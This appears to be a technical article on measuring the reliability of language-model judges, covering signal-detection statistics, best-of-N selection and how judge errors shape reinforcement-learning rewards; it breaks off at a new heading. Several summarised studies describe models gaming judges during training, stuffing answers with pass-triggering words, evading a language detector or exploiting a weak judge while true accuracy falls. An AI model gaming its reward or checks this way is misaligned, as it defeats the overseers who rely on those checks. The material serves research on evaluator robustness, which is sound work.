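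| Chance of success, p = 0.2 | 1 sample | 4 samples | 16 samples | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Judge A, made strict | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Judge B | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Judge B, made strict | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

Strictness helps judge A when there are at least two samples, but helps judge B only when there are at least seven. With a single sample, no version of either judge beats submitting the answer unchecked, which succeeds 20% of the time. Iyengar found a similar loss with a real judge of software fixes. When the agent made only one attempt, requiring the judge's approval cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%.

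Judge C does much less harm here than in ranking. Its ceiling is 0.43 with its original thresholds and 0.63 when both are raised until F is 0.106 overall. With a single threshold for all lengths, it would reach 0.65. The bias still affects which answers get picked. If half of the samples are long, about two-thirds of those C accepts at its original thresholds are long. Only 35% of these long answers are good, compared with 58% of the accepted short ones.

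Real judges can be lenient enough for the ceiling to matter. Iyengar used the verdicts of eight language models on answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A judge picked at random accepted 93.1% of the right answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones. Taking the majority of nine such verdicts raised these figures to 95.5% and 53.4%. False passes grew proportionally more than correct passes, which lowers the ceiling calculated from the pooled rates, but the average of the ceilings for individual problems barely changed. The judges shared many of their errors, with a third of the wrong answers accepted by at least six of the eight. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, majority voting reduced false passes by a quarter and raised the average ceiling from 0.57 to 0.64.

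### Picking the highest score

A judge that returns scores can instead choose the highest-scoring of N samples. This best-of-N method uses no pass mark, so general leniency does no harm as long as the scores still distinguish the answers. With two samples, the chance of success is p² + 2p(1 − p) × AUROC. For p = 0.2, this is 0.35 for judge A and 0.29 for judge B.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, worked out what happens as N grows. They prove that best-of-N and rejection sampling with an ever stricter threshold approach the same limit:

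mp / (mp + 1 − p)

Here m is the slope of the ROC curve at its bottom left corner, where F is zero. The limit is the earlier ceiling with H/F replaced by m, its value for the strictest possible judge. If some good answers score higher than every bad one, the limit is 1.

The bell-curve model gives optimistic results in this corner. Its slope there is infinite whenever d′ is above zero, so even B would choose correctly given enough samples, but it would need many. With a threshold strict enough for F = 0.001, A takes about 18 samples to find an answer it accepts, and that answer is good 99% of the time. B takes about 200 samples, and the answer it accepts is good 84% of the time.

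With real scores, the success rate of picking the highest-scoring answer may have a lower ceiling because the scale has a top mark. Suppose a judge gives 10 out of 10 to 40% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. Once several samples have a 10, the judge can only choose among them at random. If 20% of answers are good (p = 0.2), half of those scoring 10 are good, so the judge's success rate will never exceed 50%, however many samples it sees.

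Early results don't show this limit. The gains from the first few samples depend mostly on other parts of the ROC curve, and Dorner and colleagues prove that the same early performance can lead to perfect performance later or to almost no further improvement. Knowing the AUROC is enough to calculate the gain from a second sample, but not the gain from a hundredth.

Their experiments used Qwen3 and Llama models to answer questions and to score the answers from 0 to 10, usually averaging five scores. For individual questions from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, they drew 1,000 answers, estimated each judge's ROC curve and predicted its success rate. The predictions were close to the actual rates. On one question, several judges performed almost identically up to three samples and then diverged. Across the whole GSM8K test set, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B were equally good judges with few samples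 but not with more. On both GSM8K and MATH-500, rejection sampling beat best-of-N at the same average number of samples when that number was small, but the difference disappeared as it grew.

In the math experiments, the candidates were ordinary attempts by a model. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, instead tested whether judges could find an AI research agent's original work among four to seven copies with deliberately inserted errors. The judges did worse than when they scored the original against one faulty copy at a time. Some drop is inevitable because the original has to outscore every copy, but the drop was much larger for the agents' working steps than for their final reports.

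### Why a decent correlation can hide poor choices

Developers often check a scoring judge by correlating its scores with reference scores across all the answers in a test. Landesberg's *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* shows that this correlation can be a poor guide to how well the judge chooses between answers to the same question.

The study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four responses to each. Three came from Llama-3.3-70B, which was given different instructions for one of them, and the fourth came from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 scored each response from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with reference scores supplied with the data.

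The overall correlation was 0.47, which many developers would accept. But GPT-5 chose the best response only 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random choice. It captured 21.0% of the possible gain, where 0% means doing no better than chance and 100% means always choosing the best response.

The overall correlation depends on both how well a judge identifies which prompts tend to get good responses and how well it identifies the best response to a given prompt. A judge that gave 90 to every response to an easy prompt and 60 to every response to a hard one could have a respectable correlation but would be choosing at random between responses to the same prompt.

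Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. After subtracting each prompt's average from its scores, the correlation was only 0.27. The contribution of this part to the overall correlation is

0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19) ≈ 0.06

The other 0.41 comes from agreement about prompts, which doesn't help anyone choose a response.

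Landesberg suggests that an overall correlation may be adequate for ranking whole models, but this seems too generous when the models answer the same prompts, because the prompt averages cancel out of that comparison too.

Including obviously bad answers can also make a judge look better. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and the share of the gain captured rose to 67.2%, but GPT-5 was no better at choosing among the original four responses.

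Part of the problem was the format. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of the comparisons between two responses to the same prompt were ties. Landesberg therefore gave it 7,000 pairs and asked directly which response was better. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the share of the possible gain captured rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Where the scores had tied but the reference favored one response, the direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time. GPT-5 could evidently tell many of these responses apart, and its scores had concealed it. (The 61.2% is somewhat flattering, since 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response.)

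The advantage didn't carry over to a stricter test with four responses, in which the judge compared every pair. GPT-4.1-mini captured 12.3% of the possible gain with pairwise comparisons and 26.2% with ordinary scores, while GPT-5 captured 68.6% and 79.8%. These tests used only 100 and 40 prompts, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain, but the results are reason enough to test a judge on the number of candidates it will face in use.

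## Effects when verdicts become training rewards

In reinforcement learning, the judge's verdicts change the model that wrote the answers, whereas picking the best of several samples leaves it unchanged. In a common method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each question, and the judge rewards each one with 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely. If the judge passes two answers out of eight, the average is 0.25, so the two that passed each get a push up and the other six each get a smaller push down. If it passes all eight or none, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question.

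In most of the studies below, the judge is an answer key or a set of unit tests (small programs that check whether code gives the right output). These judges are accurate enough that researchers can add known kinds of error and see how they affect training.

### Random error and the sign of J

Suppose a share b of the model's answers to a question is bad. A good answer earns H on average, a bad one earns F, and the group's average is H − Jb, where J is H minus F. Subtracting the average gives

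good answers: H − (H − Jb) = Jb

bad answers: F − (H − Jb) = −J(1 − b)

With a perfect judge, the two pushes would be b and −(1 − b), so random error multiplies both by J. Making the judge more lenient has no effect if it raises H and F by the same amount.

GRPO also divides by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, which adds a second factor. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived how the share of bad answers then changes during training:

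rate of change of b = −η × (J/σ) × b²(1 − b)²

Here η is the learning rate. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. If J is positive, bad answers eventually disappear. If it is zero, there is no systematic change, and if it is negative, bad answers eventually replace the good ones. As long as J is positive, noise in theory changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. When 20% of a model's answers are good, it would learn from judge A at about 55% of the speed it would with a perfect judge, and from judge B at about 33%.

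Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipping unit test results. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first attempt.

| J | F | H | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
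| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The false-pass rate F alone would have been a poor predictor of how training affected the model. The model improved a little with F = 0.7 but lost nearly all of its ability with F = 0.6, because the judge with F = 0.6 passed bad answers more often than good ones.

Of the two judges with J = 0.3, the one that made only false rejections did somewhat better. The formula predicts this difference early in training, since a judge that passes very few answers has a small σ. The runs lasted only 1,410 steps, and none of the noisy runs caught up with the clean one. So the test supports the claim about direction, but it can't show that noisy training eventually reaches the same accuracy.

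### Errors tied to a feature of the answer

A model can learn to trigger a judge's errors if they depend on how an answer is written, but not if they are random. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly, and corrupted the verdicts in various ways. Each run had 500 steps, with 64 questions per step and four answers per question. They then tested the trained models on 500 new sums, sampling 16 answers to each.

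| Error added to the judge | Qwen3-1.7B, % right | OLMo3-7B, % right | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 | |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 | Ideal |
| Passes 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0 | 89.7 | Delay |
| Passes 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 | Delay |
| Rejects 20% of right answers at random | 85.3 | 89.2 | Delay |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 | Delay |
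| Rejects right answers that contain a certain formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 | Delay |
| Rejects right answers that lack that marker | 85.1 | 84.6 | Delay |
| Passes wrong answers less than 10% off | 69.2 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Passes wrong answers less than 100% off | 66.9 | 50.8 | Plateau |
| Passes anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Passes anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 | Collapse |

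In the ideal run, the judge makes almost no errors throughout training. A delayed run lags behind the ideal one but ends at a similar accuracy. In a plateau, accuracy rises and then levels off well below that of the ideal run, and in a collapse it eventually falls.

"Delay" understates some of these results. With half of its right answers rejected at random, OLMo finished 13.5 points below the clean run. It did better with half of its wrong answers passed at random, although J is 0.5 in both cases. The order was reversed for Qwen and in Rad and colleagues' test, so it isn't clear which error does more harm at the same J.

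Much of Qwen's gain came from answering more consistently rather than from new skill, since the untrained model got 53.3% right when the temperature was lowered from 1 to 0.6. The broad contrast between the kinds of error is more secure, because it held over three repetitions, with two other training algorithms, and with OLMo3-32B.

### Why wrongful rejections mostly delay learning

A judge that errs only by rejecting right answers gives the model fewer rewards but never rewards a wrong answer. If the judge rejects right answers because of their format, the model can also learn to avoid that format, which makes the errors rarer.

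Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme case in which the judge rejected every answer written in English. At first it rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen then learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models then improved at the math problems, but after a longer delay than with the formula marker.

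A model can't always avoid a biased judge's penalty. If the judge rejects every answer in one subject, whatever its form, all the answers in a group get the same reward and the model can learn nothing from them.

### How a rare false pass can end in collapse

The judge that passed anything containing "python" made few false passes at first, because few answers contained the word. But if 20% of ordinary answers are right, an ordinary answer earns an average reward of 0.2, while one containing "python" earns 1. Training therefore makes the word more common, and the false-pass rate rises until nearly every answer contains the word and right and wrong answers earn the same reward.

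How much a rewarded word harms accuracy depends on what else the models change when they use it. When the judge favored "python", the models replaced their usual working with something that looked like Python code, followed by a made-up output, so almost every answer was wrong. When it favored "Certainly", they opened with the word and then mostly did the sum properly. Their accuracy stopped improving because the judge no longer distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones, but the reward didn't push them away from a sound method.

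Measuring J would not have given a warning. These judges passed every right answer, so H was 1 and J was 1 − F, which can't be negative. Under the rule for random errors, training would at worst stall. The rule fails here because it requires all bad answers to be equally likely to pass, and the model could switch to a kind that always passed.

To predict which triggers do harm, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's "conditional advantage". They take the answers that contain the trigger, compare each one's true correctness with its group's average in the way GRPO does, and average the results. A positive value means that answers with the trigger tend to be better than the others. They then made 51 different three-word phrases into triggers, training OLMo once with each. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

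| Phrase that guarantees a pass | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct working, even when they were rare at first, and led to a plateau. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse if they were common, but rare ones tended to disappear as the model learned to solve the problems properly. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model trained on it ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering.

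Each trigger phrase appeared in 5–15% of answers at the start, so this experiment doesn't show how rare a trigger must be to be safe. But a trigger the model never produces does no harm. An instruction-tuned Qwen model that never wrote "python" learned as if the judge were perfect.

Reducing a judge's initial false-pass rate can make training worse. In one experiment, the judge passed near misses only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but both models, especially OLMo, did worse than when it accepted near misses in both directions. This is probably because accepting errors in only one direction rewards a model for consistently overestimating or underestimating.

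Most feature biases are weaker than these triggers, which guaranteed a pass. When "python" led to a false pass only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the models didn't exploit the word at all. Judge C's length bias is of this weaker kind. If 20% of a model's answers are good at either length, C passes 55% of the long ones and 29% of the short ones, so training would push the model to write longer answers. But even if every answer became long, J would be 0.52, so C would still reward quality, though less strongly than it does with short answers.

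Egashira and colleagues also tested a judge that passed wrong answers of a particular length. Most length ranges were hard for the models to hit, and the usual result was a delay. A general preference for long answers is probably easier to satisfy.

Using the exact check, which gives perfect verdicts, on one step in ten turned the plateaus into delays, even though the models kept using the trigger. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step.

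### Why studies disagree about noisy rewards

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and sometimes inverted the test results for a whole group of answers. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the average score late in training was within one point of the clean run's 0.890. At 30% it was about two points lower, and at 40% the loss was substantial. The study had only 90 validation problems, and the 95% interval for the 20% condition ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

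Inverting a whole group is an unusually mild error. It exactly reverses every push from that group, so if it happens with probability p, the average push is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p times the clean one. At p = 30%, 40% of the signal remains. Flipping individual results at the same rate gives the same J but also scrambles the order of answers within the group. In Plesner and colleagues' runs with 10% noise, Qwen's best score was 0.891 with group flips and 0.864 with individual flips, compared with 0.900 without noise.

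Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found even more tolerance of noisy rewards in mathematics. They used a different training algorithm, PPO, and flipped the rewards for every answer to the selected questions. With 40% of questions flipped, Qwen2.5-7B rose from about 5% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. Training failed at 50%, where J is zero.

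That result is weaker evidence about noisy verdicts than it seems. Lv and colleagues also rewarded the model for using phrases such as "first, I need to", without checking its answers, and it still peaked at 70.2% before declining. Qwen evidently had much of the necessary ability already and needed little information about correctness to use it. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) likewise found that models tolerate noisy rewards better on tasks they already handle well.

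Llama-3.1-8B did much worse in the same experiments. It collapsed with 30% of questions flipped, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies. J is 0.4 at that level, so the theory predicts slow learning rather than collapse. Gupta and Joshi also point out that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used Qwen, which makes the evidence for tolerance narrower than the number of studies suggests.

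Other studies that found serious harm used errors that repeat. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that training labels described in earlier work as 100% wrong included correct ones. A model trained on labels that were actually wrong scored 8–10% worse on mathematics than one trained on clean data. In a database-query task, human annotators' errors lowered accuracy by 5–12%. A wrong label rewards the same wrong answer every time. Plesner and colleagues instead drew new flips each time the model attempted a question, so those errors could average out.

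The results here also depend on the model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct labels with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all the labels were corrupted, while Llama models earned high training rewards but did poorly on new problems. An automatic check had marked the replacement answers wrong, so some may have been correct, as in the data that Zhu and Kang criticize.

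The training setup explains some of the remaining disagreement. Rad and colleagues assume unlimited training and no penalty for drifting from the original model when they claim that noise leaves the endpoint unchanged. With such a penalty, the endpoint in their equations depends on J. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by El Mansouri and colleagues in which random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. The study used a fixed training budget and a drift penalty, and it left out the usual limit on the size of each update. Restoring that limit recovered about six points in a short test.

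The kind of error explains much of the conflict, as Gupta and Joshi argue, but not why Llama failed under the same random flips that Qwen tolerated. A result for one model is weak evidence that another can learn from the same judge.

Real judges make a mixture of errors. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's best score was 0.871, close to the clean result, but with a 4-billion-parameter judge it was only 0.704. Both judges recognized over 90% of passing results. With the smaller judge, the rewards kept rising while the true score fell from its peak to 0.652, which suggests that the model was learning to exploit the judge's errors. However, the study did only one training run per judge and didn't identify what those errors had in common.

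In a separate experiment by Lv and colleagues on open-ended questions, a reward model (a model trained to score answers) that was 75% accurate worked almost as well as one that was 85% accurate. One that was 65% accurate did much worse, but its scores also clustered near the middle of the scale, so low accuracy may not have been the only cause.

### Leaky unit tests

Errors that repeat don't always give the model something to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied the false passes that occur naturally in MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks with about three tests each. A wrong program that passes these tests does so every time. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 tasks, using either the original tests or about a hundred extra tests per task as the reward, with five 400-step runs for each reward.

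The original tests gave 8.37 points more training reward. On held-out tasks, scored with the extra tests, the model trained on them was only 0.20 points worse, with a 90% interval from 0.42 better to 0.74 worse. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests also barely changed during training, from 14.5% to 15.2%. (Not all of these were real errors. On inspection, only about half of the programs were definitely wrong, and many of the others had failed because of faults in the extra tests.)

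The model seems to have kept making mistakes it already made, rather than learning new ones to exploit the tests. Zhang found the same kinds of wrong output in samples from the untrained model. When a correct program and an incorrect one in the same group both passed, they earned the same reward, so the comparison between them didn't favor the incorrect one. The gaps in the tests also differ from task to task, so probably no single habit, like writing "python", would earn a pass on every task.

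This is somewhat reassuring about small models and short runs, but training produced little improvement that the leaky tests could have reduced. Training with either reward added less than three points on held-out MBPP tasks and less than two on HumanEval+, another set of Python tasks. The interval includes a loss of 0.74 points, which would be about a third of the average gain.

A check that took little compute, run before training, predicted which tasks would have a higher share of false rewards. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, measured the share that failed the extra ones. Across tasks, this share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false passes among the programs rewarded during training.

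## Measuring discrimination with labelled answers

Zhang could measure false passes because the extra tests served as gold labels. Whether a judge guards a release, ranks models or supplies rewards, the steps for measuring its discrimination with such labels are much the same:

1. Collect good and bad answers from the task the judge will work on.
2. Label them before anyone sees the judge's verdicts, which might sway the labelers.
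3. Check that the defects range from gross to subtle, and add any kinds that are missing.
4. Run the judge with the prompt, settings and parser it will have in use.
5. Calculate H, F, d′ and c, with intervals.
6. If the judge returns scores, repeat step 5 at every pass mark.
7. Repeat the calculation for each slice.

### Collecting good and bad answers

A random sample of real answers is the most faithful source, but it may contain few bad ones. In Jain and colleagues' study, labelling 5,062 pieces of feedback took 200 person-hours, or about two and a half minutes each. Only 330 were invalid, so finding each invalid one took about 36 minutes of labelling.

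Making bad answers out of good ones is quicker than having experts label answers. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) set aside about 1,494 school math questions and changed the numbers in half of the correct answers, which gave them 747 good answers and 747 bad ones. For programming tasks, they inserted bugs. However, an altered number may be easier or harder to spot than the mistakes a model makes by itself.

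The good answers should also resemble the bad ones, or a judge can do well by using a shortcut. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* tests whether judges notice when an answer cites an internet standard that a newer one has replaced. It pairs each faulty answer with the same answer to the same question, but dates the question before the replacement, so the citation is correct. In a pilot, one open model flagged almost every old citation whatever the date, so it would have scored very well on the faulty answers alone.

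The defects need to vary in subtlety because they have a large effect on the results. Here is an invented judge that passes 90% of good answers:

| Defect in the bad answers | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross, such as answering another question | 0.02 | 3.34 | 0.39 |
| Moderate, such as one wrong step | 0.20 | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Subtle, such as a missing condition | 0.60 | 1.03 | −0.77 |

The judge, its threshold and the good answers are the same in every row. The judge would appear discriminating and rather strict if tested only on gross defects, but weak and lenient if tested only on subtle ones. Its measured bias changes because the midpoint between good and bad answers moves as the defects get subtler.

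Real judges show the same dependence. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge whose F rose from 0.32 to 0.83 as the model writing the answers got stronger. The judge wrongly rejected only 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of the problems, but 49% of those to the hardest quarter.

People may also misjudge which cases are hard for a model. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, compared human ratings of 1,600 news summaries with ratings by 17 small open models. They counted a case as hard for a group if the group's ratings were far from those predicted by the summary's overall quality and the raters' strictness. Consistency with the source article was hard to rate for the models in 75% of cases and for the humans in 51%. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. So a test set that seems suitably varied to its makers may still contain few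 cases that are hard for the judge.

### How many answers to label

If F is 0.30, its 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7/n), where n is the number of bad answers. A margin of 10 percentage points requires about 80 bad answers, and 5 points requires about 320. Jain and colleagues' 200 hours of labelling would have been just enough for the 5-point margin.

Judges A and B have the same F, but A passes 97.6% of good answers and B passes 70%, so telling them apart takes far fewer labelled answers. Given 30 good answers, A will pass at least 27 about 99% of the time, and B will do so less than 1% of the time.

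Thirty good answers are too few to measure A's d′ well, though, because when H is close to 1, a small change in H makes a large change in z(H). Even with 320 bad answers, the interval for A's d′ would extend roughly 1 on either side of the estimate. Narrowing that to 0.3 would take about 400 good answers.

These figures are correct only if the judge's errors on different answers are independent. Errors on answers to the same question are not, because a judge that misreads the question will probably misjudge several of them. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's errors on eight answers to one question, although the difficulty of the questions may explain part of it. By the formula for repeated votes, eight such answers are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. A set of 320 bad answers to 40 questions would then be equivalent to only about 68 independent answers,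 and the margin of error would be 11 points. Labeling one bad answer to each of 320 questions is a much better use of the labelers' time.

Calculating the intervals also requires grouping the answers by question. The usual method, the cluster bootstrap, draws questions at random, each with all its answers and with repeats allowed, until there are as many questions as in the original test. It recalculates every statistic on this new set, repeats the process a few thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of each statistic's results as the interval.

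Zhu used this method for Claude Haiku 4.5's error rate, which was 4.72% over 1,800 claims, with an interval of 2.6% to 6.9%. Treating the claims as independent would have given an interval of about 3.7% to 5.7%, which is far too narrow because three of the 13 questions accounted for 46 of the 85 errors.

### Running the judge and calculating the rates

Missing verdicts can change the result more than any choice of statistic. Zhu's judge returned an unreadable reply for 30 of the 210 answers, and the 4.72% error rate excludes them. Counting all 30 as errors would raise the rate to 18.3%. A test should treat unreadable replies as the live system does. If the system rejects an answer when it can't read the verdict, the test should count a rejection.

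A rate of exactly 0 or 1 causes a different problem, because z is infinite there. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of passes and 1 to the number of answers:

H = (good answers passed + 0.5) / (good answers + 1)

The same correction applies to F. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses it whenever a rate is 0 or 1. The corrected value depends on the size of the test. A judge that passes every good answer gets a z(H) of 2.14 if there are 30 of them and 2.94 if there are 300, so its d′ would be 0.8 higher in the larger test. The raw counts should therefore appear next to any d′ that depends on the correction.

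If the judge gives scores, the pairs of H and F from different pass marks can test the equal-variance model. If a plot of z(H) against z(F) gives a line whose slope s isn't 1, *LLMs as Signal Detectors* recommends replacing d′ with a measure called d_a:

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × (z(H) − s × z(F))

(The paper prints s in front of z(H) instead, but when s is the slope, only the formula above stays constant as the threshold moves.) When s is 1, d_a equals d′. If the points don't form a line, AUROC still works because it assumes nothing about the shape of the two distributions.

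Large differences between slices take few labels to detect. Judge C passes 45% of long bad answers and 15% of short ones, and about 33 of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Detecting a difference between pass rates of 30% and 35% with the same probability would take nearly 1,400 of each. Choosing the slices in advance helps, because one in twenty will show a "significant" difference by chance even if the judge has no feature bias.

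Slices can also come from the judge's instructions. In Zhu's study, the judge erred on 14.4% of the claims listed first on a checklist, three times the overall rate. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so rewriting a few lines might help more than replacing the model. In one error, the judge credited an answer about how refrigerators work with saying that the refrigerant passes through an expansion valve, but the answer never mentioned a valve.

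### Published rates as d′ and c

The table gives d′ and c, calculated from published values of H and F, for Zhu's judge and for Jain and colleagues' judges. It also includes three reward models from El Mansouri and colleagues and a language-model judge of competition math from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The math judge's rates are those reported by Gupta and Joshi.

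| Judge | Task | F | H | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Zhu) | Claims in science answers | 0.104 | 0.999 | 4.35 | −0.92 |
| Typical judge (Jain and colleagues) | Feedback on student programs | 0.75 | 0.96 | 1.08 | −1.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Jain and colleagues) | Feedback on student programs | 0.465 | 0.838 | 1.07 | −0.45 |
| AceMath-7B-RM (El Mansouri and colleagues) | School math | 0.020 | 0.608 | 2.33 | 0.89 |
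| Llama3.1-8B-ORM (El Mansouri and colleagues) | School math | 0.216 | 0.676 | 1.24 | 0.16 |
| RM-Mistral-7B (El Mansouri and colleagues) | Programming | 0.53 | 0.767 | 0.65 | −0.40 |
| Language-model judge (Cai and colleagues) | Competition math | 0.336 | 0.838 | 1.41 | −0.28 |

Like judge A, Claude Haiku 4.5 separated present claims from absent ones very well but accepted claims too readily. Its exact d′ is uncertain because H depends on a single wrongly rejected claim out of about 990. Two more such errors would have lowered d′ to 4.0.

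The typical judge in Jain and colleagues' study was both weak and lenient. Its row is approximate because it uses the limits they give for most of the judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro was stricter but had practically the same d′, so it was no better at separating valid feedback from invalid. At a d′ of 1.08, even a neutral threshold would pass 29% of the invalid feedback and reject 29% of the valid.

Combining the judges' votes barely helped. Jain and colleagues' best voting rule rejected feedback if at least four of the 14 judges rejected it. It passed 95.5% of the valid feedback and 69.1% of the invalid feedback, which gives a d′ of 1.20.

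AceMath-7B-RM has the opposite bias. It rarely passed a wrong answer but rejected 39% of the right ones. Reward models return a continuous score, and El Mansouri and colleagues used a cutoff to convert it to pass or fail, so this strictness is easy to change. If the bell-curve model holds, a neutral cutoff would pass 88% of the right answers and 12% of the wrong ones. Llama3.1-8B-ORM is only slightly strict, so moving its cutoff would gain little.

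Ranking the seven rows by d′ would be a mistake because d′ depends on both the judge and the set of answers. Zhu's answers repeated the checklist claims word for word, so the task was closer to spotting a sentence than to checking facts. AceMath's bad answers had altered numbers, while the invalid feedback in Jain and colleagues' study consisted of real mistakes by models.

Even when two judges are tested on the same answers, their ranking may change in use. AceMath has a higher d′ and a higher J than Llama3.1-8B-ORM, so it should have been the better training reward if the errors were random. But when El Mansouri and colleagues trained a small Llama model without correcting for the errors, it reached 52.5% with AceMath and 64.0% with Llama3.1-8B-ORM. A small Qwen model also did slightly worse with AceMath. Perhaps the models' wrong answers in training were unlike the altered ones in the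 test.

Many published results lack the figures such a table needs. Cai and colleagues' rule-based checker passed no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the right ones, but correcting its F of 0 requires the number of wrong answers. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that models checking their own answers to olympiad problems flagged only 9–13% of the wrong ones. Instead of H, it gives the probability that a flagged answer is wrong, which was close to 1. H can't be replaced by that probability, which depends on the mix of right and wrong answers.

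### Statistics that describe the test set

Zhu's study shows how several statistics that need no labels can mislead. Researchers borrowed them from educational testing, where they measure how reliable an exam is, because labels are expensive.

One of them is the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, or KR-20, which measures whether the items on a checklist tend to go together. For a checklist of K items,

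KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σp(1 − p)/s²)

where p is the share of answers credited with an item, the sum runs over the items, and s² is the variance of the answers' total scores. If the items are unrelated, s² is about equal to the sum and KR-20 is close to zero. If some answers are much more complete than others, the totals spread out and KR-20 rises.

Zhu calculated KR-20 from the judge's verdicts and got 0.522. The gold labels, which contain no errors, gave 0.523, so a KR-20 of 0.522 does not show that the judge is unreliable.

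The near-match is partly a coincidence. Errors scattered at random would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but the judge's errors were concentrated in certain answers, which raised it again. With only 13 questions, the interval for the difference between the two coefficients runs from −0.073 to 0.074, so the study doesn't show that errors leave KR-20 unchanged.

In Zhu's simulations, KR-20 depended on how varied the answers were as well as how often the judge erred. With the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, KR-20 averaged 0.01 when all the simulated answers had the same chance of including each claim, and 0.68 when that chance varied widely between answers. A judge with a 10% error rate on one test set had almost the same KR-20 (0.451) as a judge with a 20% error rate on a more varied set (0.457).

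Two other borrowed statistics look like accuracy but measure something else. The dependability index compares how far answers lie from the pass mark with how much their scores would vary if the checklist changed. Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates how often an answer's result matches the one it would deserve on a much longer checklist of the same kind. Suppose an answer passes if it contains at least five of the ten claims:

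| Statistic | Judge's verdicts | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against gold | 0.928 | 1 |
| Dependability index | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.812 | 0.781 |

On the last two measures, the judge does better than an error-free scorer. This is possible because the checklist's ten claims are a small sample of everything an answer might contain.

Zhu recommends calculating every such statistic on the gold labels too, which takes one extra line of code. The result is the value a perfect judge would get on the same answers. If the real judge's value is close to it, the statistic is weak evidence about the judge.

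Measuring how much the wording of the instructions affects a judge's grades doesn't require labels. The judge can grade the same answers under several paraphrases of the instructions. Rerunning one prompt doesn't measure this effect. In Zhu's simulations, three paraphrases give only a rough estimate.

### Models for graded scores

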